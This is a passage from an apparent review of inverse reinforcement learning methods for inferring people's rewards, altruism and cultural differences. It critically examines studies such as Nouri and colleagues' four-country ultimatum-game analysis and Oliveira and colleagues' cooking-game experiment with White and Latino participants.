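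Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with *principal angles*, which measure how much two sets of constraints differ in direction. They prove that a reward recovered from two experts transfers to any new dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough. A reward recovered from one expert can transfer to small changes in that expert's environment. For studies of groups, this favours testing people in situations with very different consequences over testing them in many slight variations of one game. Repeated dealings with a neighbour and a single meeting with a stranger are an example of two such situations.

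### Goals and errors

So far, everyone has followed the logistic rule with a positive $\beta$, so that mistakes are random and better options are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever process turns goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the result, $\pi = p(R)$, and many different pairs lead to the same result. For any behaviour at all, there are at least three:

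- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person always does the worst thing by their own standards, and wants the opposite.
- The person has no goals and acts from fixed habit.

The logistic rule also allows a version of the second pair. Group P has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a consistency of 0.5, but weights of −0.7 and −0.3 with a consistency of −0.5 give the same products and so predict the same choices. The negative values would describe people who hate money for themselves and for others but systematically choose the option they like less. The ratio of the weights is the same in both cases, so comparing ratios cannot tell them apart.

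Nobody believes this about P, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. Odd explanations like this one are about as simple as an explanation can be, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to describe both a person's goals and their biases, so it will probably be longer, and a preference for simplicity tends to favour the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

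Assuming a positive $\beta$ rules out the most absurd explanations, and few people would object to it. Subtler errors are a greater danger when comparing groups. Suppose two groups both care only about coins, but one has a discount factor of 0.45 and the other 0.9. Members of the short-sighted group help a neighbour 48% of the time, compared with 69% in the other group. A researcher who sets the discount factor to 0.9 for everyone, and the weight on coins to 1, will wrongly infer that the short-sighted group dislikes helping, with a weight of −0.9.

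### Biases the researcher knows about

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much such errors matter if the researcher models them correctly. They used simulated people because the true reward, needed to check the answer, is unknown for real people. Each simulated person planned with one built-in distortion. Some chose noisily according to the logistic rule, some were too optimistic or misjudged their control over chance events, some discounted the future too heavily, and some cared only about the best moment of an experience.

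The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions. Their reward was one of 64 possibilities, and the researcher's program knew both the list and the exact distortion. After 30 actions, every type of distortion except a distorted perception of gains and losses had a setting at which the program inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Strong optimism was the most informative.

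Mistakes can help an observer infer a person's rewards, because a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a far-sighted driver merges behind another car whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays behind if they don't, so an observer can infer the preference. Random errors can also help. If someone always takes the better option, an observer learns only which option is better, but if they sometimes take the other one, how often they do so indicates how much better it is.

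When the program treated people's systematic biases as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than treating the bias as noise.

Chan and colleagues show that irrationality does not by itself prevent a program from inferring rewards, but they do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because their program is given the planner. A researcher comparing two countries has to learn about each group's biases from other evidence, such as a separate experiment on how each group discounts the future. If the biases differ and the researcher uses one model for both groups, the errors will not cancel when the weights are compared.

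### Limits on how wrong people can be

Another approach gives up the detailed model of errors and assumes only a limit on their size. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the researcher declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$. This is the most that the demonstrator's average reward can fall short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward that respects all the limits:

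$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : \text{shortfall}(r, k) \leq \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k \,\}$$

For example, suppose group P's weights are positive and add up to one, and the researcher assumes that P's average shortfall in any choice is at most 0.45. P chooses the equal split over (8, 2) 35.4% of the time, which keeps the average shortfall within that limit only if the weight on own gain is between 0.38 and 0.71. P's choices between (7, 5) and (8, 2) raise the lower end to 0.51. The remaining range includes the true weight, 0.7. But if the researcher trusts P more and sets the limit at 0.3, the range narrows to between 0.59 and 0.64, which looks more precise but excludes the true weight.

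Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards, and the true reward always stays in it if the limits are valid. Kim and colleagues also prove that a group of poor demonstrators can be enough to recover what a perfect one would want, provided their mistakes are different, because each demonstrator then rules out some rewards that the others leave in.

Their main experiment used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. With one demonstrator, a perfect walker was far from optimal under the reward that the method selected, falling short by 0.389. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. The shortfall for maximum entropy IRL hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators walked past most of the portals.

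A test with a language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each called one of five arithmetic tools correctly and the others incorrectly. The new method ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one error 70% of the time on average. Maximum entropy IRL did so only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The approach replaces one assumption with another, because the researcher must now set limits on the demonstrators' errors. If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. That may work for a robot with a measurable task, but social preferences have no comparable measure. The set of possible rewards also always includes a constant reward, under which no behaviour is a mistake, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's person without goals. To exclude this reward, the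 method needs an example of behaviour that the researcher already knows is worse. All the demonstrators must again share the same reward. If they came from two countries with different values, the method would treat the difference as error, as far as the limits allowed.

### Concern for others, or a taste of one's own

A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may want the colleague to succeed or may simply like handing things over. Their behaviour with this one colleague may not show which. In Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, the solution is to observe people with different partners. Each agent $i$ has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which depends only on the state and its own action, and an altruism level $\lambda_i$. In a team of $n$ agents, it pursues

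$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

An agent with $\lambda = 0$ is selfish. At $\lambda = 1$ it gives its teammates' average reward the same weight as its own, and at $\lambda = -1$ that weight is equally large but negative, so the agent is rewarded for harming them.

A researcher who observes only a single team cannot distinguish the intrinsic rewards from shaped versions of them, even if every altruism level is known. But a change of teammates works like a change of environment, because different teammates react differently to the same action. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a version of Rolland and colleagues' rank condition in which teammates' behaviour replaces the laws of the environment. If each agent appears in two teams that differ enough, the data determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough in the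 best case, since $n+1$ agents can form three teams of $n$ in which everyone appears at least twice.

A wrong estimate of altruism can fit the observed behaviour only if another error compensates for it. If the researcher overestimates how much the cook cares about one colleague, underestimating the cook's taste for handing things over might hide the mistake. But the same underestimate no longer fits the cook's behaviour with a colleague who wants something different.

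In the first experiment, simulated agents played random games for three players with 512 states. The researchers' preferred method estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards under which that behaviour is nearly stable. Its error on altruism, where 1 means random guessing, was 0.024 with four agents in four different teams and 0.352 with the same amount of data from a single team. Using several teams helped less with another method, which assumed that all agents follow the logistic rule in response to each other. Its error was 0.040 with several teams and 0.059 with one. This method had an advantage because the simulated agents did behave as it assumed, but it was less reliable in games with four players.

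The second experiment used a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, where three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver dishes, one to cook and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards, then built an artificial partner with an altruism level of their choice. They compared how well a chef did with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards. The table includes MAMQL, an existing method to which the researchers gave data from one pair.

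| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the chef's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Preferred method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

When the researchers made the MAMQL partner more altruistic, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner promoted goals the chef did not have. The partner built from three pairs helped as intended across the range from hostile to altruistic, although it had learned only from selfish and hostile chefs.

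The altruism figures are less precise than they look. The method searched for levels between −5 and 5. If "random guessing" means a guess anywhere in that range, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about a quarter of a point, which is as wide as the range of the chefs' true levels. In that case, the method could distinguish a hostile chef from a devoted one, but not a selfish chef from a slightly hostile one, and cultural differences in altruism might well be that small.

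The model also assumes that all agents are equally consistent, which causes the same problem as with groups P and Q. If one player is twice as consistent as a teammate, that player's rewards will seem twice as large as they are, and the teammate's concern for that player will seem half as large as it is.

Under this design, a study of two countries would pair people with partners from both. But the theorem requires each person to be equally altruistic towards everyone and to know what their partners want. Familiar colleagues might meet these conditions, but strangers from different countries probably would not. If people favour their compatriots, their altruism depends on the partner's country, and the extra pairings no longer separate altruism from their other aims.

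## A test across four countries in the ultimatum game

In *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Nouri, Georgila and Traum tried to determine whether groups bargain differently because of their values or because of their expectations. They fitted reward weights to ultimatum-game players from the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia, then tried each country's weights on the other three. One country's weights should work for all four if players everywhere have the same goals, but each country's own weights should work best if goals differ. Each country's own weights usually did work best, and Nouri and colleagues concluded that "cultures vary in goals, not just in conventional circumstances", though their figures support a much weaker conclusion.

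### How the test worked

Roth and colleagues ran the four-country experiment and published how often players made each offer and how often responders accepted, for the first and last rounds. Nouri and colleagues used these figures to create simulated players. A simulated American proposer, for example, offers half the money as often as the real American proposers did. Each game has five rounds, and in each round the proposer offers between $0 and $100 in steps of $10. For the three middle rounds, Nouri and colleagues blended the first-round and last-round distributions, giving more weight to the first in round 2 and to the last in round 4.

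The simulated players have no memory or individual traits. They draw every offer or reply from that round's distribution, so a player who offers 50 in round 1 is no more likely than any other to offer 50 in round 2.

The demonstrations were games between simulated proposers and responders from the same country. Nouri and colleagues fitted the weights to these games with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Each time the weights changed, a program learned a new policy by trial and error against that country's simulated players. They scored the program by the KL divergence between its choices and the human data.

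The features describe the same four quantities as the earlier model with hand-set weights: own gain, the other player's gain, their ratio and the smaller gain. But Nouri and colleagues split these quantities into 33 yes-or-no features, such as "own gain is at least 60", and paired each feature with every possible action. This gives 363 weights for a proposer, who has eleven possible offers, and 66 for a responder, who can only accept or refuse. Further features pair an action with an exact running total, such as "own total is 150 and the offer is 20".

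These weights are hard to read as values. When a responder accepts an offer of 40, twelve of the proposer's features switch on together, including "own gain is at least 60", "the other's gain is at least 40" and "the smaller gain is 40", each paired with the action of offering 40. They are never on separately, so no data could show which of them the proposer cares about. Feature matching would give all twelve the same weight, because they always have the same average. A proposer can get only 22 results in a single round (eleven offers, each accepted or refused), so the 363 weights determine at most 22 different rewards. Since each reward belongs to one offer, the reward function can favour the offers that people made most often, whatever those offers earned.

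### Comparison with random and selfish rewards

Before testing any country's weights on the other countries, Nouri and colleagues compared them with a random reward and with a reward that counted only the player's own money, which they treated as the prediction of classical game theory. The table gives the scores, where lower is better. Those for the random and fitted rewards are medians over many runs.

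| Country | Proposer: random | Proposer: money only | Proposer: fitted | Responder: random | Responder: money only | Responder: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.95 | 19.82 | 2.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 4.01 | 4.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Israel | 3.68 | 16.11 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Yugoslavia | 9.28 | 3.49 | 1.73 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The fitted rewards did best in all eight cases, so the method can reproduce behaviour at least roughly. But the comparison is uneven because the fitted reward had hundreds of adjustable weights and the money-only reward had none.

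The money-only reward was also paired with a *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. In population A, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering 40, so a deterministic program would offer 40 every time. Suppose A's real proposers also want only money, but 40% of them overestimate the risk of refusal and offer 50. The program never offers 50, so strictly the divergence is infinite. The published scores are all finite, presumably because the calculation replaced zeros with some tiny number. If that number was one in a million, the program would score about 3.9 on a population that shares its goal exactly. A score like the 4.86 for Japan is therefore weak evidence about whether Japanese proposers care only about money.

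The scores for the United States and Israel are harder to explain this way. They imply that the money-only program's offers hardly overlapped with people's offers. Proposers in those countries may have offered amounts far from the most profitable ones, or the program may not have learned which offers were profitable.

Deterministic choice also affects the fitted rewards. Every game starts in the same state, so a program always makes the same opening offer, whereas people's opening offers varied. In round 2 it can make at most two different offers, depending on whether the responder accepted the first, and in round 3 at most four. Nouri and colleagues note that the programs can still produce a range of offers because the running totals differ from game to game. But the simulated proposers in the demonstrations ignored those totals, so to imitate the variety among people, a program has to make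 its offers depend on past winnings when the demonstrated offers did not.

### Borrowing another country's reward

In the main test, Nouri and colleagues trained a program with each of the four rewards against responders from each country. For example, they trained a program with the Japanese proposers' reward against American responders, then compared its offers with those of American proposers. The last column repeats the random reward's score from the first experiment.

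| Trained and tested in | US reward | Japanese reward | Israeli reward | Yugoslav reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, proposer | **2.84** | 7.32 | 14.13 | 11.78 | 3.95 |
| US, responder | **0.08** | 6.77 | **0.08** | 19.10 | 0.61 |
| Japan, proposer | 7.71 | **1.58** | 4.89 | 14.25 | 4.01 |
| Japan, responder | 14.94 | **0.11** | **0.11** | 15.25 | 0.64 |
| Israel, proposer | 3.92 | 5.93 | **1.27** | 19.52 | 3.68 |
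| Israel, responder | 7.62 | 6.95 | **0.10** | 13.08 | 0.58 |
| Yugoslavia, proposer | 3.32 | 7.90 | 19.84 | **1.73** | 9.28 |
| Yugoslavia, responder | 7.51 | 8.16 | 0.12 | **0.06** | 0.57 |

A country's own reward was best in six of the eight rows and tied for best with the Israeli reward in the other two. Nouri and colleagues took this to confirm that the weights are specific to each culture.

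But a country's own reward had an advantage unrelated to culture. The algorithm had tuned it until a program trained against these simulated players matched that country's data, while the borrowed rewards were tuned to data from other countries. The same pattern could appear if Nouri and colleagues had split the American players into two random halves, fitted a reward to each and swapped them. They did not try this, nor did they hold back any individuals to test the weights on. The simulated players can generate any number of games, but more games only reproduce the same published distributions more precisely.

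The size of the failures is the strongest reason to doubt the cultural explanation. In 19 of the 24 cases, a borrowed reward did worse than a random one. With the Yugoslav reward, the program scored 19.10 on American responders, far worse than the 0.61 for a random reward. Even if people in these countries value different things, it's hard to believe that Yugoslav values would predict Americans' responses worse than a random reward, partly because responders in all four countries accepted most offers. A score near 19 probably means that the program refused almost every offer.

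### Copying behaviour worked better than borrowing rewards

Nouri and colleagues also compared each program with the other countries' data without retraining it. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the score of a responder program copied unchanged from the country at the top. The second is the score of a program trained in the country on the left using the reward from the country at the top.

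| Tested on responders in | From the US | From Japan | From Israel | From Yugoslavia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 6.77 | 0.25 / 0.08 | 0.15 / 19.10 |
| Japan | 0.13 / 14.94 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 15.25 |
| Israel | 0.08 / 7.62 | 0.18 / 6.95 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 13.08 |
| Yugoslavia | 0.06 / 7.51 | 0.24 / 8.16 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.06 |

For responders, the copied programs scored between 0.06 and 0.27 in other countries, and the American program matched the Japanese, Israeli and Yugoslav data better than those countries' own programs did. For proposers, the copied programs' scores were higher, from 1.05 to 5.76, but the Japanese program was the best match for American, Israeli and Japanese proposers. By Nouri and colleagues' figures, a country's own program fitted its data best in three of eight cases, although they write that it did so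 in most cases.

The contrast within each cell is more important. On American responders, the Yugoslav program scored 0.15 and the Yugoslav reward scored 19.10. Both come from the same country, so a difference in values between Yugoslavs and Americans can't explain the gap.

Expectations cannot explain it either, because a responder knows the offer before replying and the simulated proposers do not react to refusals. If the reward depended only on the current round, the best reply to an offer of 30 would be the same in every country, and retraining would change almost nothing. The remaining possible explanations are the features for running totals and the training itself. A reward learned in Yugoslavia has weights for the totals that came up there. American proposers make different offers, which lead to totals where the Yugoslav demonstrations never constrained the weights. Nouri and colleagues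 suspect that some programs had not finished learning, despite more than 1,000 iterations, because the number of possible states was so large.

Deterministic choice magnifies small errors of this kind. Suppose the reward for accepting an offer of 30 is 0.01 higher than the reward for refusing it, so the program always accepts. If the weights for past winnings lower the reward for accepting by 0.02, the program always refuses. Under the logistic rule with a choice consistency of 1, the same change would lower the chance of accepting only from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

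Nouri and colleagues fitted many rewards for each country, one per run, and for the borrowing test they chose rewards with scores near the median. The reward behind the second number in a cell may therefore differ slightly from the one behind the first. That difference would still not support the cultural interpretation, because it would mean that rewards with similar scores at home can lead to completely different behaviour abroad. Scores at home also varied between runs. For example, the Japanese proposers' own reward scored 0.74 in one experiment and 1.58 in the other.

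Such failures are a known risk of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two environments in which actions have little effect on what happens next. The exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour in both almost as well as the true reward does, but it performs very poorly in a third environment where actions matter.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) demonstrate a problem even closer to this one in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, they fitted one reward that depended on both the state and the action, and another that depended on the state alone. When they changed the consequences of the actions, the first reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random, while the second led to the best possible behaviour. In another test, an agent had to reach a target in a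 maze after a wall had moved. The rewards that included actions encouraged it to follow its old path, which was now blocked. Nouri and colleagues attached every weight to an action, so their rewards could fail in the same way.

One reward, that of the Israeli responders, worked well in all four countries. It scored 0.08 in the United States, 0.11 in Japan, 0.10 in Israel and 0.12 in Yugoslavia, equal or close to the score of each country's own reward. Nouri and colleagues had said that if cultures share their goals, one set of goals should be satisfactory for any population, and for responders they found such a set. This doesn't prove that responders in the four countries want the same things, since other rewards fit as well, but the data give no reason to think they want different things. No proposer reward worked in all four countries. However, copying another country's proposer program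 gave a better match than borrowing its reward in 11 of 12 cases, so the proposer results are open to the same doubts.

### One predictor for each country, or one for both

A researcher can also test whether knowing a player's country helps predict behaviour, without inferring any rewards. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures* (2010), Haim, Gal and colleagues studied students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel who played Colored Trails with non-binding agreements. The students believed they were playing against other people, but their partner was an adaptive computer program. The researchers then used standard machine-learning methods to predict four things from features such as the current scores, the generosity of an offer and how well the players had kept earlier agreements.

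Haim and colleagues trained a predictor for each country and another on pooled data from Lebanon and the United States, but not Israel. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The fourth column of figures combines the separate Lebanese and American results, weighted by the number of cases in each, so that they can be compared with the pooled result.

| Prediction | Israel | Lebanon | US | Lebanon and US, separate predictors | Lebanon and US, one predictor |
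|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far the player keeps an agreement | 84.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 87.3 |
| Whether the player accepts an offer | 70.4 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| Whether the player reaches the goal | 94.7 | 93.9 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Whether the program reaches the goal | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

Haim and colleagues conclude that separate predictors do as well as pooled ones or better. The advantage is substantial only for accepting offers, where the separate predictors were right 38 more times out of 469. They were right five more times out of 276 for keeping agreements, and five more out of 923 for reaching the goal. For reaching the goal, Haim and colleagues contrast the 93.9% accuracy for Lebanese players with the pooled 85.3%, but the American predictor did worse than the pooled one, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

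Much of the advantage over the pooled predictor in predicting acceptance comes from how much more often players accepted offers in the United States (about 75%) than in Lebanon (about 39%). Someone who guessed "accept" for every American decision and "refuse" for every Lebanese one would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the pooled predictor. The 70% is approximate because the acceptance rates Haim and colleagues report may not match the tested decisions exactly. For example, they give both 60% and 56% for Israel. A pooled predictor that took the player's country as an input could have learned this difference, but Haim and colleagues did not report one.

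The accuracies probably overstate how well the method would predict the behaviour of new people. Haim and colleagues randomly split individual decisions into training and test data, so the same player could appear in both. For the two predictions about reaching the goal, each offer in a game counted as a separate case, though all of them shared one outcome. The table also shows the best of several algorithms for each cell, with features chosen by hand for each country.

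The study therefore supports using a country label to predict whether someone will accept an offer, at least when they play against this program. It does not test transfer, because Haim and colleagues never used a predictor trained in one country on players from another. Since the predictors have no reward weights, a difference between countries could come from values, expectations or anything else that affects play.

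### What a stronger test would add

The easiest improvement would be to add a baseline from within each country. For example, a researcher could fit weights to half of the Americans, then compare how well those weights and the Japanese weights predict the other half's behaviour. Repeating the fit from different starting points would show how much the weights vary on the same data.

The reward should also depend on a few plain outcomes. Removing the actions from the features, as Fu and colleagues did, would only partly solve the problem. Every accepted offer leads to its own division of the money, so a reward built from a long list of yes-or-no features could still assign an arbitrary number to each division. A single weight on the other player's gain is much more restrictive, because the same weight has to account for every offer. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior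 in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted a model of this kind to the same four-country data. It combines the two players' earnings linearly and adds a component for uncertainty about payoffs, so behaviour need not be deterministic. They found that responders in all four countries had, on average, a negative weight on the proposer's earnings. This suggests that the countries share at least the direction of one preference, though the size of the weight could still differ.

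Even two numbers can be hard to recover from ordinary play. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, simulated proposers who divided 1,000 units. Each proposer had one number for how much it valued wealth over fairness and another, $v$, for how much it followed its own values instead of the local norm:

$$\text{demand} = v \times \text{demand based on values} + (1 - v) \times \text{demand based on the norm}$$

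The proposer estimates the norm as the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen responders refuse and the highest it has seen them accept. Suppose the estimate is 500. A proposer whose values favour 700, with $v = 0.5$, demands 600, and so does a proposer whose values favour 600, with $v = 1$. If different replies raise the estimate to 600, the first proposer's demand rises to 650 and the second's stays at 600. Nouri and colleagues wanted to draw this same distinction between goals and conventions, and it can be seen only when the environment changes.

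Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested their program under favourable conditions. They gave it the decision rule, the proposers made no random errors, and it tried every combination of the two numbers in steps of 0.01. After ten rounds it still found a unique answer in only 57.4% of cases. Asking proposers what they would have demanded if a past reply had been different raised this to 83.5%, with an average of 1.8 extra questions. Playing further rounds with unusual replies, such as refusing low demands and accepting high ones, raised it to 86.7% but took 8.2 extra rounds. The questions would be harder for real people to answer, since they may not remember a particular round or know what they would have done.

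A study of several countries could apply the same idea by having people in each country play several versions of the game. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing the versions in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then requests demonstrations from whichever environment would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. As with the theorems about two environments, a researcher would have to apply the method separately within each country. For bargaining, useful versions might vary the chance that an offer goes through, or how much the responder gains for each dollar the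 proposer gives up.

Nouri and colleagues planned to examine whether a reward learned in one game or role would carry over to another, which would test their conclusion better than more offers in the same game. If the weights were on plain outcomes, a researcher could fit them to American responders and then use them, with the real acceptance rates, to predict American proposers. If American weights predicted American proposers better than Japanese weights did, and Japanese weights were better for Japanese proposers, the advantage could not come from tuning the weights to the proposers' data, because they would have been fitted to responders' decisions.

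## A test with two groups in a cooking game, carried to new tasks

Nouri and colleagues planned to test a reward learned in one game on another. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) carried out such a test. It fitted one reward function to White participants and another to Latino participants, all in the United States and all playing a cooking game. It then used both rewards in new kitchens and in a problem about donating money. By its measures, the agent with the Latino participants' reward was more generous in every setting, as the Latino participants had been in the original game. No people took part in the new tasks, so it is unknown whether the rewards predict what people would do in them.

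### Giving up time to help

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in separate kitchens joined by a counter, which the researchers call the cooperation bridge. Each chef makes onion soup, which takes three onions and earns 10 points. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further. The left chef can put an onion on the bridge for the other to use, but this takes time away from making soup.

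Each participant played three 60-second rounds with a partner who, unknown to them, was a computer program. In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easy kitchen, and the program asked for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, the participant had the difficult kitchen. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a program that put onions on the bridge for them and the other half to one that never did.

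The 190 White and 110 Latino participants identified themselves as such. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latinos as more collectivist. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, also mentions earlier studies by two of the researchers, in which young children raised in Latino American culture were unusually generous. (Collectivism may be a poor guide to generosity, though. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, reports a survey in which Americans rated relationships above their own accomplishments more than Chinese people did, the opposite of what most cultural psychologists had guessed.)

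In round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001), but it is only about 0.4 standard deviations, and group membership explains about 4% of the variance. The standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) were larger than the averages, which suggests that many people gave little or nothing and a few gave a lot. A single reward for each group therefore averages over people who played very differently.

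The per-soup figures are hard to reconcile with the training data, which also come from round 1. Participants took 476 onions to the bridge and 2,482 to their own pots. The onions in their own pots were enough for at most 827 soups, so participants gave away at least 0.58 onions per soup overall, more than three times the average across the two groups. Perhaps the averages leave out some of the most generous players, those who gave away onions but never finished a soup. Or the figures may be the share of onions given away, which was 16% overall. Oliveira and colleagues do not explain the difference.

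### From kitchen moves to a reward

Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings into 2,958 short demonstrations, which they call traces. Each trace starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. The researchers fitted four reward functions: one to the Latino participants' traces, one to the White participants' traces, and, for comparison, one to only the traces that ended at the bridge and one to only those that ended at the pot.

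The reward depends on 18 inputs. Six give the agent's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, and four give the direction it faces. Another four mark squares on the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand. The last four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent is holding an onion, and whether the other agent is holding one. All 18 describe the situation rather than the action taken, which avoids one of the problems with the ultimatum-game rewards.

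A small neural network turns the 18 inputs into a reward. The fitting method, maximum entropy deep IRL, adjusts this network instead of the reward weights that the original maximum entropy method adjusts. It raises the reward for states that participants visit more often than the trained agent does and lowers it for states they visit less often.

The network has 200 units between its inputs and its output, which gives it roughly 4,000 adjustable numbers. The effect of one feature can depend on all the others, because the network isn't a weighted sum. Oliveira and colleagues still report a single value for each of three features, without explaining how they extracted it. Both groups put a high value on onions in their own pot. The Latino participants' reward gave higher values to an onion on the bridge and to the other agent holding an onion than the White participants' did. If the value of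 onions in the pot is 1, the other agent holding an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino participants' reward and 0.08 in the White participants'.

The donation problem relies on these two numbers, but the traces are poorly suited to measuring them. A trace ends when the onion reaches the bridge, so it never includes the other chef picking up the gift. During a trace, the other chef can be holding an onion only if they fetched it themselves or had received it earlier.

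Even with longer traces, the two features would be hard to separate. Suppose a gift spends one step on the bridge, and the other chef then carries it for four. Ignoring discounting and any onions the other chef fetches, the gift is worth 0.4 if each step with an onion on the bridge is worth 0.4 and the other chef holding one is worth nothing. It is also worth 0.4 if the bridge is worth nothing and each step the other chef holds an onion is worth 0.1. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour in the kitchen, but only the second gives the agent a reason to donate money.

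### Six new kitchens

To compare the rewards, Oliveira and colleagues defined a *sharing ratio*. They rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it along a path that ends with sharing an onion and along a path that ends with cooking it:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step when sharing}}{\text{average reward per step when cooking}}$$

If a reward averages 0.3 per step on the first path and 0.6 on the second, its ratio is 0.5. The reward inferred from the Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one inferred from the White participants. Both ratios were between those of the two comparison rewards. The comparison rewards' ratios did not reach 0 or 1 because the two paths share some features, such as holding an onion.

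The ratio describes a reward, not the number of onions given away. A press release from the University of Washington says that the agent trained on Latino participants' data gave away more onions, but the paper does not report a count for either agent. In the paper's one example for each group, the agent trained on Latino participants' data shares an onion and the other agent cooks it.

For the first test of transfer, Oliveira and colleagues created six new kitchens by changing the starting positions, the location of the onions and the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. They kept the rewards from the original kitchen and did no further training. The Latino participants' reward had the higher sharing ratio in all six kitchens, and both rewards had relatively high ratios in the three where sharing was quicker than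 cooking.

This shows that the order of the two rewards did not depend on one floor plan. The order could have reversed, because the network's inputs include positions, and a reward that was high for certain squares might have been high for the wrong ones in a new kitchen. But the test is mild, because the task, the features and the two possible destinations for an onion stayed the same, and the researchers checked only which reward had the higher ratio. The human participants played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows how often either group would share in the new ones.

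### Keep or donate

The second test replaces onions with money. At every step, an agent either keeps its money or donates one unit to another agent. Each agent then pays one unit in expenses, or two units 20% of the time. The first agent starts with 5 units and receives 5, 10 or 15 more every 6, 8 or 10 steps. The second starts with 2 units and receives only 2 on each payday. The first agent therefore earns an average of 1.25 units per step and the second earns 0.25, while each pays 1.2. The first agent barely covers its own expenses, and the second quickly runs out of money without help.

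None of the kitchen inputs exist in this problem, so Oliveira and colleagues translated two of them by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Each new feature is on when the agent in question has any money at all. The values came from the kitchen:

| Reward learned from | Other agent has money | Own money |
|---|---|---|
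| Traces without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Traces with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The researchers added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, then trained an agent with each reward. Over 100 episodes of 100 steps, the agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often than the one with the White participants' values. It still donated more often than the other one when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed how often the larger expense occurred. The agents tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the other agent in the episode had run out.

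Each step without money lowers an agent's reward by 2, because it loses the reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 1. With the Latino participants' values, that sacrifice is worthwhile only if it keeps the other agent in money for more than 2/0.27, or about 7.4, extra steps, compared with more than 25 with the White participants' values. Giving away spare money lowers the agent's reward much less, because the reward depends only on whether it has any money, not on how much. This explains why the agents gave when they were rich.

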